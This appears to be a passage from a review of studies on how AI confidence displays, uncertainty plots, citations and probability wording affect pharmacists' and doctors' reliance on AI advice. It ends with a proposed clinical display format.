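Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for medicine from this experiment in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. They report that stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, but showing its record on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confidently wrong. The table supports the contrast between overall accuracy and the record, but the gains were small, and the researchers recruited the people without AI separately instead of assigning them at random.

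The claim about confident errors doesn't fit the original results. People who saw the record were more likely to follow those errors than people who saw only the suggestion. They followed them somewhat less than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment also couldn't test whether a poor record would expose a misleadingly high confidence score, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which the two signals agreed.

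In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at misleading confidence. In their study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The advice was right half the time. When high confidence accompanied right advice and low confidence accompanied wrong advice, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points. This difference is closer to an effect of discrimination than of calibration, the term Fregosi and colleagues use, because the helpful labels separated right advice from wrong.

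### Trials with pharmacists and doctors

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images. Each checked 100 prescriptions alone and 100 with an AI whose advice to accept or reject was right 82% of the time. Half saw only the advice, and the other half also saw a plot of the AI's uncertainty. The table converts the published rates into errors per 100 prescriptions, 24 of which contained the wrong drug.

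| | Wrong drugs approved | Right drugs rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.5 | 4.1 | 91.3% |
| Advice only | 2.3 | 3.5 | 94.2% |
| Advice and uncertainty plot | 1.2 | 5.7 | 93.1% |

Pharmacists who saw the plot approved about half as many wrong drugs as those who saw only the advice, but rejected about two more right ones per 100. This slightly lowers overall accuracy, but it is preferable if a wrong drug could kill and a needless rejection means only a second look.

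The evidence is thinnest for the most dangerous case, in which the AI approves a wrong drug. Each pharmacist faced only two such cases. Pharmacists with the plot rejected the drug in 25 of 30 decisions, and those without it in 23 of 30. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take nearly 600 such decisions in each group.

The pharmacists also rated their trust in the AI after every prescription. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, found that the plot had increased trust by the end of the trial, and that an AI error reduced trust by more than a correct recommendation raised it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes trust falling sharply after errors even when a system was performing as expected. Telling hospital staff how many errors to expect may reduce this effect,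 but the pharmacist trial didn't test that.

Training doctors to use AI critically doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 85%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, and the effect on the three altered cases was probably larger.

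The most direct evidence that a confidence display can help comes from a trial with 72 doctors, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The trial again used six cases, with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors saw only ChatGPT-5.1's advice. The second group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

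The trial doesn't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the case ratings, though Behzad's results suggest that the ratings mattered more. The ratings were averaged across three models from different families. Planted errors may be easier for those models to detect than errors that language models make on their own, which several models often share.

### Citations as a signal of confidence

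Doctors may also judge an answer by its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. They then saw a model's answer with citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

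The overall figures don't show how strongly the doctors' behaviour depended on the citations. The table also includes dermatologists from a separate experiment, reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

| | Switched to right advice when wrong | Kept own right answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, a citation seemed to support the advice | 77% | 35% |
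| Chanda and colleagues, no citation seemed to support it | 34% | 92% |
| *Psychological Factors* | 10% | 86% |

Citations were a useful signal on the whole. The model was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors saw support in at least one citation, and on 66% of the rest. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so doctors who already found the advice convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

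The dermatologists in the other experiment made the opposite mistake. They rarely followed wrong advice, but when correct advice would have fixed their error, they ignored it nine times out of ten. A hospital therefore can't tell whether its staff trust AI too much or too little without measuring both kinds of error.

### Words and numbers

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped lead the office that produced the estimate, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and was surprised to learn that a State Department official had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. His 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes the episode and proposes fixed ranges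 for such phrases.

The US intelligence standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, now does the same. Its 2015 version gives these ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
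| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive uses "confidence" to mean the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, and it bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An AI display should also distinguish the two, because "high confidence" could mean either that the answer is probably right or that it rests on good sources.

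Fixed numerical ranges for probability phrases help only readers who know the ranges. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues found that people in 24 countries read the phrases in international climate reports as closer to 50% than the reports' authors intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase reduced the gap. Labels such as "high" are no clearer. Fregosi and colleagues note that some researchers have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium.

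Even a reader who knows the scale may need more precision at the top. "Almost certain" covers error rates from one in 20 to one in 100. If an error does as much harm as 49 right answers do good, the threshold for acting on an answer is 98%, and a reader can't tell from the phrase whether an answer is above it. Models don't follow any official scale unless developers make them, and Shi and colleagues note that models' verbal statements of uncertainty often don't match how much their answers vary.

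The format of a confidence number also affects how people use it. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) studied people screening images for skin cancer. A calibrated percentage wasn't enough to help them rely on the AI appropriately, but a frequency, such as "right in 80 of 100 cases like this", did help. Frequencies didn't solve the problem entirely, since participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, still less often than the AI by itself.

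### Trusting every confident answer

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%.

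If staff accept a deployed system's answers at 70% confidence as often, and as quickly, as its answers at 98%, that is a sign they trust it too much. A high acceptance rate is a less clear sign and doesn't prove overtrust, because staff should accept nearly all the answers of a system that is right 98% of the time. The hospital can also grade the answers later and compare how often staff accepted the right ones and the wrong ones. If the two rates are the same, the staff's review isn't catching errors.

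To find out whether the AI changed someone's mind, the hospital has to record that person's answer before they see the advice, at least for a random sample of cases. It should also record their own confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19% of readings after seeing AI output but changed the classification in only 10%. Some of these changes may have come from reading the image twice, since the study had no second reading without AI.

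### Ignoring warnings that come too often

In a 2006 review of 17 papers, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides may have been right, because most warnings about a rare danger are false.

In the hospital with 200,000 prescriptions a year, 1,000 of them dangerous, a checker that flags 95% of the dangerous orders and 5% of the safe ones will produce 950 true warnings and 9,950 false ones. A pharmacist who finds that about ten in 11 warnings are false may stop reading them carefully. If staff ignore half the warnings at random, they will catch about 47.5% of the dangerous orders instead of 95%.

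Stated confidence can help if it separates warnings that are likely to be true from those that aren't. Suppose 1,000 warnings each have a 60% chance of being true and the other 9,900 each have a chance of about 3.5%. The hospital could interrupt the pharmacist only for the first 1,000. It couldn't drop the rest, which would contain about 350 dangerous orders, but it might send them through a less demanding check, such as an automatic comparison with published dose limits.

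As staff stop paying attention, they override a larger share of warnings over weeks, and the time they take to dismiss each one falls to a second or two. The strongest sign of inattention is that they override the 60% warnings almost as often as the 3.5% warnings. The hospital should also grade a sample of overridden warnings, because the log doesn't show whether an override was correct or careless.

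### Hedging everything

A system that attaches "this may not be accurate, please consult a professional" to every answer avoids sounding overconfident, but gives people no reason to treat one answer differently from another. Unnecessary doubt also leads people to reject good advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured how often participants whose initial answer was wrong rejected correct advice, on a scale where 1 means they rejected it as often as they accepted it. The score was 0.53 when the AI expressed high confidence and 5.96 when it expressed low confidence.

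When a system over-hedges, its records show most answers with the same phrase or within a narrow band of percentages. Staff repeat questions or look up the answer elsewhere, whether or not the system was right. Checking how often answers with each phrase are right shows whether the doubt was justified. If answers containing "possibly" are right 97% of the time, the system is underconfident. If they are right 97% of the time for common drugs but 55% for new ones, the phrase hides a difference that the display should show. Rewording won't help if no available signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

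### What a display should contain

These experiments suggest a short display that gives the confidence in each answer and what the user should do with it. For a drug-interaction question, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer | No dangerous interaction |
| Confidence | Almost certain: right in 98 of 100 similar cases |
| Basis | 450 graded answers about adults, September 2026 |
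| Limits | Not tested on children or on drugs approved this year |
| Action | Above the hospital's 95% limit: routine check only |
| Source | The passage that supports the answer, with a link |

The confidence line combines a phrase with a frequency so that nobody has to remember what the phrase means. The number of graded answers matters because 98% correct on 450 answers is compatible with a true accuracy of about 96% to 99%. Staff also need to be able to look up the definition of "similar cases", since a broad group's average could hide poor performance on some patients. The system's overall accuracy belongs in the training material because it doesn't help anyone decide about the case in front of them.

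The source line should show the passage itself so a pharmacist can check whether it supports the answer. Longer explanations should stay hidden until someone asks for them. A study of 220 doctors, reported by RSNA, the radiology society, gives another reason for caution. *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) found that doctors agreed with the AI more often, and decided faster, when it gave explanations specific to each image.

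If confidence is below the limit, the screen should withhold the answer and show only the reason and whom to ask. The radiologists' results suggest that people struggle to disregard a wrong suggestion once they have seen it. For the riskiest decisions, the system could ask for the user's answer before showing its own. This takes extra time, and its benefit is uncertain because Chanda's and Fregosi's experiments both used that order but did not compare it with showing the advice immediately.

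No trial has tested this whole combination on real patients. A hospital could randomly assign the new display to half its pharmacists and compare how many dangerous orders each group approves and how many safe ones it sends back. Asking staff which display they prefer would be a poor substitute, because Fregosi's participants rated high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice even though some of the confident advice was wrong.
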